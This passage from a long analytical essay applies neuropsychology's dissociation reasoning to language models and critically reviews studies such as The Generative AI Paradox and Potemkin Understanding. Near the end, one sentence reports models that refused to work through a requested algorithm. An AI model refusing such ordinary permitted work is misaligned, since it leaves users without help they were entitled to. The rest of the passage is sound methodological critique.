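Some of these alternatives can be ruled out by the scores alone. Here are three patterns, with each patient's score on task I followed by the score on task II:

| Patient A | Patient B | Patient C | What the pattern rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 50 | 20, 40 | none | Not even a single resource that helps both tasks |
| 80, 30 | 40, 60 | none | A single resource that only ever helps |
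| 80, 30 | 40, 60 | 90, 65 | A single resource that always helps or always harms each task |

In the first row, A does better on task I than on task II and B does the reverse, but A beats B on both tasks, so this could be a resource artefact. Suppose A has 80 units of one resource and B has 20. The score on task I equals the number of units, and the score on task II rises in a straight line from 40 at 20 units to 50 at 80 units. These assumptions produce all four scores in the row. The two lines cross at 44 units, so a system with more than that does better on task I and a system with less does better on task II.

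In the second row, each patient scores higher than the other on one task. Shallice's test compares the patients with each other on each task, and by that test this pattern rules out a resource that only ever helps. It doesn't rule out a quantity that helps one task and harms the other. For example, the score on task I could equal the number of units of this quantity a patient has, and the score on task II could equal 90 minus three quarters of that number. Patient A, with 80 units, would then score 80 on task I and 30 on task II, while patient B, with 40 units, would score 40 and 60.

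Davies describes networks in which Christopher Kello and colleagues changed a single number, a multiplier on the input to the hidden units. The networks did better on new items when the number was low and on exceptions to the rules when it was high. Similarly, a language model's tendency to give long answers could improve its stories but lower its score on a test that accepts only one-word answers.

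Patient C rules out this kind of trade-off as well. In order of their scores on task I, the patients are B, A and C, and their scores on task II are 60, 30 and 65. If both scores depended on a single quantity, and each kept moving in the same direction as that quantity grew, the task II scores would only rise or only fall across this order. Instead, they fall and then rise. John Dunn and Kim Kirsner named this pattern a reversed association in 1988. It requires two scores to rise together in one comparison and to move in opposite directions in another. Unlike the argument from the second row, this argument doesn't assume that the resource is helpful.

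Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, agree that on this assumption a reversed association rules out a single process. But Dunn and Kirsner also concluded that the two processes must be independent of each other, and Kadlec and van Rooij show with a counterexample that this doesn't follow. Let the first process have strength p and the second have strength −p², so that the first completely determines the second. Task I depends on their sum, p − p², which rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If task II depends on p alone, the scores are:

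| p | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Both scores rise from the first row to the second and then move in opposite directions, which is a reversed association. This pattern can show that more than one process is involved, but not that each task has its own process or that the processes vary independently. Fine-tuning might create such a case if it strengthened one process in a model and correspondingly weakened another.

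### Dissociations that appear by chance

Real scores are noisy, though the argument so far has treated them as exact. Suppose a score counts as normal if it is within two standard deviations of the healthy average. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average.) A patient who scores 1.9 standard deviations below average on one task and 2.1 below on another is classed as normal on the first and impaired on the second, despite doing about equally badly on both.

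John Crawford and two colleagues therefore proposed in 2003 that a dissociation should also require a statistically significant difference between the patient's two scores. Crawford and Paul Garthwaite's Revised Standardized Difference Test improved the comparison with a control group in 2005.

How unusual a gap is depends on how closely the two scores are correlated. If both scores are expressed in standard deviations and their correlation is r, the gaps between them have a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r). Take a patient whose scores are 1.2 apart. With a correlation of 0.84, the typical spread of gaps is 0.57, and only about 3 per cent of people would have a gap that large in either direction. With a correlation of 0.35, the spread is 1.14 and about 29 per cent would. (This leaves aside the corrections that a small control group requires.)

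Both correlations come from real patients in Rome, whom Bates and colleagues used to count how often dissociations occur. If two scores were unrelated, half of all patients would be above average on one and below average on the other. About 6 per cent would meet a stricter criterion, at least one standard deviation above average on one task and one below on the other. The counts were lower when the scores were correlated:

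| | Naming objects and naming actions | Understanding and repeating sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 157 | 130 |
| Correlation | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Above average on one, below on the other | 20 (about 79 expected if unrelated) | 46 (65 expected) |
| Met the stricter criterion | 0 (9 to 10 expected) | 3 (about 8 expected) |

A patient who can name objects but not actions is therefore more surprising than one who can understand sentences but not repeat them. Bates and colleagues suggest plotting the two scores against each other and drawing an ellipse around, say, 90 per cent of the patients. Patients outside it are unusual given the correlation, even if neither score is extreme. They also warn that a low correlation may just mean one of the tests is unreliable, in which case noise alone will produce many dissociations.

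In a comparison of 50 language models, if generation and comprehension scores were unrelated, about 25 models would be above average on one and below average on the other.

### Circular evidence and unlimited patients

In *What do double dissociations prove?* (2001), Van Orden, Pennington and Stone object instead that the evidence is circular. Neuropsychologists look for "pure" cases, in which damage has affected only one module. But to decide which cases are pure, they need a theory of what the modules are, which is what the cases were supposed to reveal. When a patient doesn't fit the theory, they can call the case impure or split a module in two, so they never test the assumption that there are modules.

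The charge of circularity is partly fair when researchers choose their cases after seeing the results. It applies equally to an experimenter who tries thousands of ablations and keeps the few that affect only one task. But a researcher who fixes the criteria in advance and reports every case can find that no clean dissociation exists, so the reasoning need not be circular.

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) asks what researchers could learn from an unlimited supply of patients. Glymour represents the mind as a diagram of boxes and arrows, and generously assumes that all healthy people share the diagram, that damage only deletes boxes or arrows, that an ability fails if any part of its path is missing, and that every possible combination of damage eventually turns up.

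For example, two inputs (heard and printed words) and two outputs (speech and handwriting) give four abilities: repeating, writing to dictation, reading aloud and copying. Suppose that all four pass through one central box. A patient who has lost only reading aloud would refute this. The patient can still copy, so the path from print to the centre is intact, and can still repeat, so the path from the centre to speech is intact. Reading aloud uses only these two paths, so it should have survived.

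Glymour concludes that the important question is which combinations of abilities occur, not whether researchers call them associations or dissociations. In Glymour's example with six possible diagrams, a researcher can find the right one without a double dissociation by always choosing the diagram that allows every observed combination and as few others as possible. This method eventually settles on the right diagram, though the researcher can never be sure that the next patient won't change the choice. Some other diagrams remain impossible to tell apart, such as two that differ only by an extra box on a path that several abilities share.

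Identifying the structure becomes much harder once damage can be partial. If reading aloud requires more from the central box than the other abilities do, slight damage to the box could remove reading aloud alone, so the patient whose case refuted the single box would no longer rule it out. Glymour calls the task "hopeless" under these conditions, unless researchers already know how much each ability requires from each part.

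### Inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts that the counterexamples are possible but denies that they undermine neuropsychology. They show that a double dissociation doesn't logically entail separate components. But data never logically entail the theory that explains them, and Davies finds it hard to locate neuropsychologists who clearly claimed otherwise. Davies argues that they were inferring the best explanation, which means listing the serious candidates, a list the networks made longer, and choosing the one that is most probable and explains the most. Davies gives Glymour a similar answer, that evidence from patients doesn't have to provide a guaranteed method for discovering the structure of the mind, as long as it can shift support from one theory to another.

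Davies illustrates the shift with a "cartoon brain" that has only two locations, and with made-up probabilities. If one system performs both tasks, the probability that two patients show a double dissociation is 0.001. If there are two systems, they are equally likely to each be spread over the whole brain or to be in different locations. If they are spread out, the probability is still 0.001. If they are in different locations, it is 0.1 when the two patients' lesions are in different places and zero when they are in the same place, which averages 0.05 if the lesions' locations are unknown. The probability of a double dissociation under the two-system theory is therefore (0.001 + 0.05)/2 = 0.0255.

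This is 25.5 times the probability under the one-system theory, so by Bayes' theorem the evidence multiplies the odds in favour of two systems by 25.5. Someone who started at 100 to 1 against would end at about 4 to 1 against. If researchers also know that the lesions are in different places, the factor rises to 50.5.

Davies is right about the logic, but most of the dispute is then about the figure of 0.001 for the probability that a shared system produces a double dissociation. The counterexamples matter because they suggest that shared systems may do so more often than people assumed. If the figure were 0.05 and everything else stayed the same, a double dissociation would be equally probable under both theories, and finding one would favour neither.

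An experimenter can estimate how often random damage to a language model produces a double dissociation, but nobody can measure this for human brains. In Davies's example, knowing where the lesions are helps only if the two systems are in the same places in both patients. Two copies of one model meet this condition because they are identical before they are damaged.

### What an experiment on a language model has to do

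An ablation experiment can support separate components for generation and comprehension if it meets these conditions:

- Each damaged copy should beat the other on one task, and the experiment should also include the undamaged model and a copy with both lesions. In the invented example from the first section, the undamaged model scored 90 for writing and 88 for answering, copy A scored 89 and 41, and copy B scored 44 and 87. If a copy with both lesions scored 43 and 40, it would be far below the undamaged model on both tasks, while A and B differ in opposite directions. Together they form a reversed association with large differences, which no single trade-off can explain.
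- The experimenter should make many random lesions of the same size and report how often they produce the same pattern. The gaps should also be larger than those that appear when the same model takes different versions of the tests.
- The items used to choose what to disable should not be used again to measure the effect. Otherwise the experimenter may simply be selecting lucky lesions, as someone could with Plunkett and Bandelow's 13,720 copies.
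- Damage should increase in small steps, so that the experimenter can see how quickly each task fails. This supplies some of the knowledge about demands that Glymour found missing for patients.
- The two tasks should be as similar as possible in answer format, length and familiarity from training. If writing means continuing ordinary prose and comprehension means choosing between lettered options, the lesion may affect the handling of options.
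- The experimenter should check what the disabled part does in the undamaged model, and whether other parts compensate for its loss. If it normally contributes to both tasks, the better explanation is that they depend on it to different degrees, as concrete and abstract words did in Plaut and Shallice's network.

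## GPT-4 tested on understanding what it can generate

The best-known evidence that language models generate text they don't comprehend comes from undamaged models. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of tasks, one testing generation and the other comprehension, and compared their scores with those of humans. This is a task contrast, probably the weakest kind of dissociation test. The paper's main merit is that it turned a common suspicion about chatbots into a claim that an experiment could refute.

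### The hypothesis in words and symbols

The hypothesis compares a model with a person who generates equally well. For a task t, it is:

g(human, t) = g(G, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(J, t) > ε

Here g is a generation score and u is a comprehension score. G is the model that generates, and J is the model that takes the comprehension test. In words, if a person and a model generate equally well, the person will comprehend better by more than a margin ε. West and colleagues want this margin to be "reasonably large" but don't give it a value.

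Suppose GPT-4 writes an acceptable summary 90 per cent of the time and picks the right summary from a list 70 per cent of the time. If people who write equally well pick the right one 95 per cent of the time, GPT-4 trails them by 25 points and the hypothesis holds. If they pick it only 72 per cent of the time, picking is hard for everyone and the hypothesis fails, even though GPT-4's own two scores are 20 points apart.

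West and colleagues measure comprehension in two ways. Selective evaluation gives the model the same problem twice, once as an open question and once as multiple choice. For example, a model might name the capital of Canada, and then in a separate trial pick it from Washington DC, Toronto, Ottawa and London. Interrogative evaluation asks the model questions about text it generated. For example, a model might write a story about three people baking a cake, and then have to answer whether Tim added the frosting before or after baking.

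### Results on 13 datasets

Between July and September 2023, West and colleagues ran the selective test on 13 datasets, with 500 examples from each. Five datasets covered common sense, three dialogue, two reading comprehension, two inference from one statement to another, and one summarization. Crowd workers judged whether each generated answer was acceptable. For the multiple-choice version, the score was the percentage of correct choices.

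On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at generating and lost to them at choosing. Both models did so on 7 datasets, which makes 17 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset. If every comparison with people were a coin toss, we would expect six or seven such combinations, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

These results are better evidence than a gap between a model's own two scores, because the model outperforms people at generating but people outperform it at choosing. This pattern passes Shallice's check for a resource artefact, and it doesn't fit the idea that choosing is harder for everyone.

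But crossed scores point to separate components only if both subjects started with the same architecture, and GPT-4 and a crowd worker didn't. A lorry can pull more than a sports car and is slower, but neither has separate engines for pulling and speed. At most, the crossed scores show that GPT-4's abilities are balanced differently from a person's.

### Where the human scores came from

Even that conclusion depends on the human scores, which have several problems.

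For generation, the "human" answers were the datasets' own reference answers, which crowd workers rated in the same way as the models' answers. But 11 of the 13 datasets were multiple-choice tests, so these answers were often terse options that weren't written as replies to open questions. In one example, the question is why Austin goes to a bar and has a drink after a rough day at work. The reference answer is "Settle down", while the model's answer is a full sentence about relaxing and escaping from stress. When West and colleagues asked workers which answers they preferred, the workers often chose GPT-4's, for reasons that included length and elegance. Both sets of answers scored high for correctness, so the models' lead in generation may be partly due to the brevity of the reference answers.

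The hypothesis is about a person who generates as well as the model, but the people who wrote the reference answers were not the ones who took the multiple-choice tests. Since nobody was measured on both generation and understanding, the size of the usual human gap between them is unknown.

The human scores for choosing are probably too high as well, because three workers answered each question and West and colleagues used the majority answer. If each worker were right 85 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time (0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15). West and colleagues did not take a majority vote for GPT-4. They also sampled its answers randomly instead of using greedy decoding, which can lower a multiple-choice score because the model sometimes outputs an option other than the most probable one.

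The two scales also aren't equivalent. An open question about Austin has many acceptable answers, but the multiple-choice version has only one, so a slight error may still earn full credit on the open question but none on the multiple-choice version.

### The fall from 100 to 19 per cent

In a test on XSUM, a summarization dataset, GPT-4 had to pick the correct summary of a document from four options. When the wrong options were summaries of other documents, it scored 100 per cent. West and colleagues then made harder wrong options by replacing up to two names or similar details in the document with others of the same type and having GPT-4 summarize the altered version. GPT-4's score fell to 19 per cent, while people stayed highly accurate.

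Random guessing on 500 questions would give about 25 per cent, and nearly always between 21 and 29, so GPT-4's 19 per cent is too low for guessing. Something must have made it favour the wrong summaries. It may have done so because it had written them, which made them the sort of text to which it gives a high probability, whereas a person had written the correct one. A preference for its own style could then have hidden whatever comprehension it had. West and colleagues report the same trend for GPT-3.5, which hadn't written the options. This counts somewhat against the explanation, although the two models come from the same company and may write alike. Wrong options written by people would have made a better test.

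With the same model and documents, changing the wrong options took the comprehension score from perfect to worse than guessing. Whether GPT-4 "generates better than it comprehends" on XSUM therefore depends on which options the experimenter uses.

### Questions about the model's own text

West and colleagues ran the interrogative test on three datasets. For XSUM, the model received a summary, wrote an article to fit it, and then picked the best summary of that article. For the dialogue dataset Mutual+, it wrote the conversation leading up to a given line and picked the best continuation. For HellaSwag, a commonsense dataset, it wrote the context before a given sentence and picked the sentence that fitted best. West and colleagues kept only the texts that people judged correct.

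GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often made errors when answering questions about their own texts, and people did better on the same questions. The paper gives these scores only in a chart without printed numbers, so it's hard to say exactly how large the gaps were.

West and colleagues assumed that people would answer such questions about their own writing almost perfectly, and didn't test it. The assumption is plausible for short texts that people can reread. It also fits Bornstein and Hendricks's finding that comprehension typically preceded and exceeded production in a study of more than 100,000 children (cited in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, 2026). But human scores can be lower than researchers expect. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examines an earlier comparison in which people had done better than models. When people could no longer reread a statement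 after seeing the question, their scores dropped significantly and a 2023 model, Falcon-180B-Chat, beat them.

The story about the three friends building a house comes from a separate, informal exercise in which the researchers looked for simple questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so it gives no error rate. Some of the errors are also debatable. When asked how many times Bob, the architect, sketched the house, GPT-4 answered that the story mentions him doing so once. This is true, since the story attributes the years of sketching to all three friends. Its answer that the whole story contained only one design is harder to defend. GPT-4 also answered that the plumbing went in after the walls, following the order of the story. The researchers marked this wrong because builders usually do the plumbing first.

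GPT-4's answers about a story of three scientists are a more convincing example of failure. It answered that the scientists studied blueprints before they decided to build a spaceship, but then answered that they studied them because they were planning to build one. The two answers are hard to reconcile, whatever the reader's standard.

### Image generators with separate judges

For images, Midjourney was the generator and other models took the comprehension tests. West and colleagues explicitly allow this, and the published version of their hypothesis has separate symbols for the two models, whereas the October 2023 preprint had only one. But if the two models can differ, the inequality is trivial to satisfy, since Midjourney paired with random guessing would do so too.

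The image scores don't show generation ahead of comprehension in absolute terms. On one set of prompts, PaintSkill, Midjourney produced a matching image 52 per cent of the time. The best version of BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, got 89 per cent of its questions right, and people got 98 per cent. West and colleagues still describe generation as the stronger ability because they assume most people would draw worse than Midjourney.

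Newer systems that both interpret and generate images often have the opposite problem. *GENIUS* (2026) turned its image-generation tasks into questions and found that models frequently understood what the context required but failed to draw it. *GIR-Bench* (2025) suggests this happens partly because many of these systems connect a language model to a separate image generator through a narrow interface, which loses details such as exact counts. We know from the design of these systems, rather than from a dissociation, that they have separate components.

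### Whether difficulty explains the gap

An appendix to *The Generative AI Paradox* reports a reversal in GPT-4. West and colleagues asked it for text that met strict conditions, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the last. They then asked GPT-4 whether its text met the conditions, testing 13 types of condition with 50 examples of each. It was often better at answering this question than at writing the text. They attribute this to such conditions being easy to check but hard to satisfy.

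Difficulty therefore explains much of the gap between generation and understanding. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) argues that generating under constraints is harder than sampling freely from a model. A model given an open request for a story can avoid anything it handles badly, but it can't do that when asked a question about the story. An experimenter can probably make generation look better than understanding in almost any system by leaving the generation task open enough and asking precise enough questions, or make it look worse by setting strict constraints and asking easy questions.

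Difficulty alone still doesn't explain why people found the hard XSUM options easy and GPT-4 didn't. What makes a task difficult must differ between people and GPT-4. That difference might come from separate components, but it might also come from a bias toward certain styles, trouble with long options, or training on far more ordinary text than multiple-choice tests.

People also show a gap between production and comprehension. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (Lam, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested models with verbs that suggest who caused an event. After such verbs, people produce pronouns differently from how they interpret them. Some models, especially larger ones, showed a similar asymmetry, though it depended on the wording of the prompt.

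### Follow-up tests on models from 2023 and 2024

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, had models answer 905 trivia questions and then grade other models' answers. They ran the experiment in December 2023:

| | Answered correctly | Graded correctly, on average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 66% | 70% |

GPT-4's gap comes almost entirely from one weak model, Vicuna-13b, whose answers often contained extra questions it had invented. GPT-4 graded only 64 per cent of Vicuna's answers correctly, but 88 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 87 per cent of PaLM-2's, which is about as accurate as GPT-4 was when answering the questions itself. PaLM-2's reversal is suspicious too, because PaLM-2 was a very lenient grader that accepted 262 of 313 wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly itself.

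Oh and colleagues also report that GPT-4 failed to mark about 7.7 per cent of its own answers as correct. They treat this as support for West and colleagues, but they don't make clear whether the figure covers only correct answers. Since 12 per cent of GPT-4's answers were wrong, GPT-4 may have been right to reject some of them.

In *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) scored generation and comprehension on the same scale. They had each model answer every question several times. The generation score was the average quality of one of these answers drawn at random, and the comprehension score was the average quality of the answer the model picked as best. They tested 14 models on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, and in 54 of 56 tests the models were not reliably better at picking than at generating. In mathematics, for example, GPT-4-turbo scored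 93.6 per cent for generation and 94.3 per cent for comprehension.

A difference of zero means that picking added nothing, because a model that picked at random would get the same score as one that generated. It doesn't show that the two abilities are about equal. Picking could add nothing because the model can't tell good answers from bad ones, or because its answers to most questions are either all right or all wrong. Suppose that a model's answers are all right for 80 of 100 questions, all wrong for 10, and evenly split for the other 10. Picking at random would score 85 per cent on average, and picking perfectly would score only 90.

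Jiang and colleagues also substituted easier wrong answers on trivia and found that models became much better at picking answers than at generating them, which matches the XSUM result. Stronger models tended to gain more from picking, though the gains were small.

West and colleagues suggest that models learn to reproduce text, and learn to understand it only where that helps them reproduce it. Jiang and colleagues tested two models trained mainly to fill in missing stretches of text instead of continuing it. One of them, Flan-T5-XXL, scored 28.7 per cent when generating trivia answers and 34.5 per cent when picking them, a larger gain than any of the ordinary models showed on trivia. This supports the suggestion, but the training data also differed, so it isn't clear that the training objective was responsible.

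### Tests of newer models

Nobody seems to have rerun West and colleagues' full design on models from 2025 or 2026, so the original scores are best treated as historical. Newer experiments use other tasks and give mixed results.

The gap persists in at least one area. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) found that reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, produce reasoning well but can fail badly at evaluating it. This may be because a model works out the right answer itself and then accepts any solution that reaches it, even if the steps are invalid. People are typically better at evaluating reasoning than at producing it, so this result is close to the original paradox.

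*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found the opposite gap, with models better at judging whether answers are acceptable than at listing all the acceptable answers. With their reasoning modes off, GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Opus scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging on one type of problem. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing and Opus 0.08 lower. The strongest models had a smaller gap on simple problems, but both still had a large one on computer code. Listing every acceptable answer is a demanding form of generation, so this again looks like the effect of strict constraints.

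*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions with impossible premises, such as one in which Jake holds more club cards than a set contains. When models had to answer, many just did the arithmetic. They were much better at noticing the fault when prompted to check for one. A test of generation alone would therefore have recorded a failure of comprehension, even though the models could recognise the problem.

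On factual questions, the gap seems to depend on training. *The Future of Facts* reports experiments with invented facts in which models were better at verifying than at generating, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts. If the gap can appear or disappear as the same model sees more data, it is poor evidence of a fixed division between components.

West later advised, in *Hidden Capabilities and Counterintuitive Limits in Large Language Models* (2024), against expecting one ability in a language model to imply another, as it often would in a person. This is more modest than claiming that models don't understand what they write, and the 2023 experiments support it fairly well. A firmer conclusion about current models would require a rerun in which the same people write and choose, single human answers replace majority votes, and the wrong options don't come from the tested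 model.

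## Models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that the models they tested could define a concept but often failed both to recognise examples of it and to produce them. This is a split between explaining a concept and using it. It differs from the split between generation and comprehension in *The Generative AI Paradox*, because definitions and examples are both generated text.

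### Why an exam can test a person

A few questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will get the definition wrong and will get every haiku wrong in the same way. So a person who defines a haiku correctly can probably also write and recognise one.

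The formal version starts from all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each piece x as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and H is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S for which this is true:

if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

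A person who answers a keystone correctly must have the right interpretation. A model might not, because its interpretation might be outside H, the set of ways people interpret the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for a model that answers the keystone correctly but gets other cases wrong. They conclude that exams built for people are valid for models if models can misinterpret concepts only in the ways people do. Neuropsychologists make a similar assumption when they treat two patients as damaged versions of one system.

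The argument is valid, but its use in an experiment depends on whether a definition really is a keystone for people.

### 32 concepts and seven models

The experiment covered 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model defined each concept once, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the 224 definitions correct. They then looked at how the models did on three tasks when they had defined the concept correctly:

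- Classifying. The model decides whether an example fits the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game-theory examples. For the biases, psychologists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- Generating. The model writes an example that meets extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity".
- Editing. The model changes an example so that it fits the concept or stops fitting it, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

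The models failed 40 per cent of the generating tasks, 40 per cent of the editing tasks and about 28 per cent of the classifying tasks. The paper reports the last figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate on yes-or-no questions, so that a score of 1 is equivalent to random guessing.

In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked for text in this scheme, it used words that don't rhyme, then correctly judged that they didn't. The model produced bad text and judged it well, the reverse of what happened with GPT-4's story about the house. Rhyme may be unusually hard for language models because tokens don't directly represent sounds.

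The results also vary a lot by domain. These are the failure rates averaged across the seven models, without the doubling:

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory the models were much better at recognising examples than at producing them, but for psychological biases they were better at producing examples. The demands of the tasks probably explain most of this difference. A game-theory prompt could require a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse), and a program checked the answer. For the biases, the model wrote a passage showing two biases and avoiding a third, and psychologists judged it. The samples are also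 small. Gemini 2.0, which failed every generating task in game theory, was given at most nine.

### How often models contradict themselves

A model could fail these tasks because it has a wrong but stable idea of the concept, or because its answers are inconsistent. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether each text was an example.

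The models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and under 2 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself 52 per cent of the time in game theory, slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Yet it had the lowest failure rates of the seven models on generating and editing, so self-contradiction is a poor measure of how often a model misuses a concept.

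This test resembles the one in which West and colleagues asked GPT-4 about its own texts. The low scores of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 (2 per cent) suggest that reasoning models had nearly closed that gap by 2025, at least for short examples.

In a further test, models wrote new exam questions, answered them, and graded both those answers and versions they had deliberately tried to make wrong. About 31 per cent of the grades differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a grader can also miss errors. But the figure could also be too high, because a model may try to make an answer wrong and leave it correct, in which case an accurate grade is counted as a mistake.

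### Are definitions just easier?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding even in people. The post also objects that the researchers never gave the tasks to people, though it says people would probably fail less often than the models. Both objections seem right. However, some of the post's corrected figures are wrong, because it halves all the failure rates when the paper had doubled only those for classifying.

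Mancoridis and colleagues answer versions of both objections. When they required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, the models did only modestly better on further questions. This is decent evidence that a weak keystone isn't the only problem. To show that the tasks weren't too hard, they list mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. But selected mistakes don't show how often people would fail, and I expect many people who can define Pareto optimality would struggle with the payoff table.

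A model can also get a definition right by reproducing familiar text from its training data. Many textbooks define a haiku in nearly the same words, whereas most of the examples in these tasks were new.

Answer format matters too, especially for small models. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) measures models' grammatical knowledge from their probabilities and compares it with their answers to explicit questions. In the best-resourced languages, the gap for Google's Gemma 3 base models was 47 percentage points at 1 billion parameters but only 7 at 27 billion. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports a similar result for planning problems. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations judged candidate answers correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the models themselves.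 Some of the classifier's lead may come from its training on the task.

### Newer models on rules they have to work out

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapts the design to ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule. The definition is a Python program that carries out the rule and can be tested on many new grids. The other tasks include judging whether a pair of grids follows the rule, creating a new pair, and working out a "before" grid from an "after" grid.

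The models no longer did better at defining a concept than at applying it. On 400 public puzzles, the five models wrote a correct program 57 to 79 per cent of the time and inverted the rule 77 to 91 per cent of the time. The high score for definitions in the earlier study was therefore probably due in large part to familiar wording, though writing a general program is also harder than inverting one grid.

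The models still made mistakes after writing a program that solved the puzzle's own examples. These error rates come from the paper's counts:

| | Judging pairs | Creating a pair | Inverting the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 18% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7% | 18% | 7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 17% | 22% | 14% |

On 50 newly written puzzles, the pooled rates were higher, at 19, 40 and 30 per cent, but many of the programs behind these figures were wrong. At least 128 programs solved a new puzzle's own examples, but only 67 passed the full test on further grids.

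Beger and colleagues put more weight on consistency. On the public puzzles, a model's program agreed with its other answers 99 per cent of the time when those answers were right and 21 per cent when they were wrong. A correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer, so the low figure is nearly automatic, though they take it as evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly stated. Cases where the program agrees with a wrong answer are more informative. GPT-5.4's program agreed with 65 per cent of its wrong inversions, which suggests that the model had the rule slightly wrong and applied it consistently.

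Much of the remaining failure seems to be ordinary unreliability. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed all five tasks. The model failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials when it did each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2 per cent when it did a single task five times. Switching between uses of a rule therefore adds only about five percentage points to the failure rate from repetition alone.

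### Stating a procedure and executing it

A similar gap appears with procedures. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, the same model described the method correctly, used these two numbers as its example, and concluded that 9.90 is larger. Zhang calls the ability to explain a method "comprehension", but this report treats an explanation as generated text.

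Zhang attributes the gap to separate pathways for instructions and execution. The evidence comes from 250 arithmetic problems, each written as an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts..."), as an equation, and as a word problem with its answer. In LLaMA2-7B-chat, the vectors for the instructions formed a cluster far from those for the equations and word problems. This is weak evidence for separate pathways, because the texts differ in vocabulary and purpose, and a model would probably represent them differently whatever its structure. Zhang didn't disable any part of the model to test whether one ability survived without the other.

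In the decimal example, Claude made the comparison correctly while explaining the method, which is evidence against a missing ability. Interference from other uses of the numbers better explains the error. When Zhang had LLaMA2 continue "9.11 is a", it produced words such as "day" and "tragedy", but it continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal".

Zhang also argues that a transformer can't multiply exactly in a single pass, partly on the grounds that multiplication falls outside TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. But multiplication of whole numbers is in TC⁰, so this argument doesn't show that exact multiplication is impossible. Training may still fail to find a solution.

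Length explains part of the gap in other cases. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, can be described in a few sentences, but carrying it out with 10 discs takes 1,023 moves. A model that got each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would finish without an error only about 36 per cent of the time (0.999¹⁰²³). This fits the finding in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models broke down at about the same number of discs even when they were given the algorithm. Length alone doesn't explain why one model made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but failed within 50 moves with 12.

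Sometimes the model doesn't attempt the procedure at all. *AlgBench* (2026) lists cases where models used brute force instead of the requested algorithm or refused to work through its steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a model that writes a correct program but can't follow it can run the program instead. This solves the practical problem, but the execution then happens outside the model.

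### When a reminder is enough

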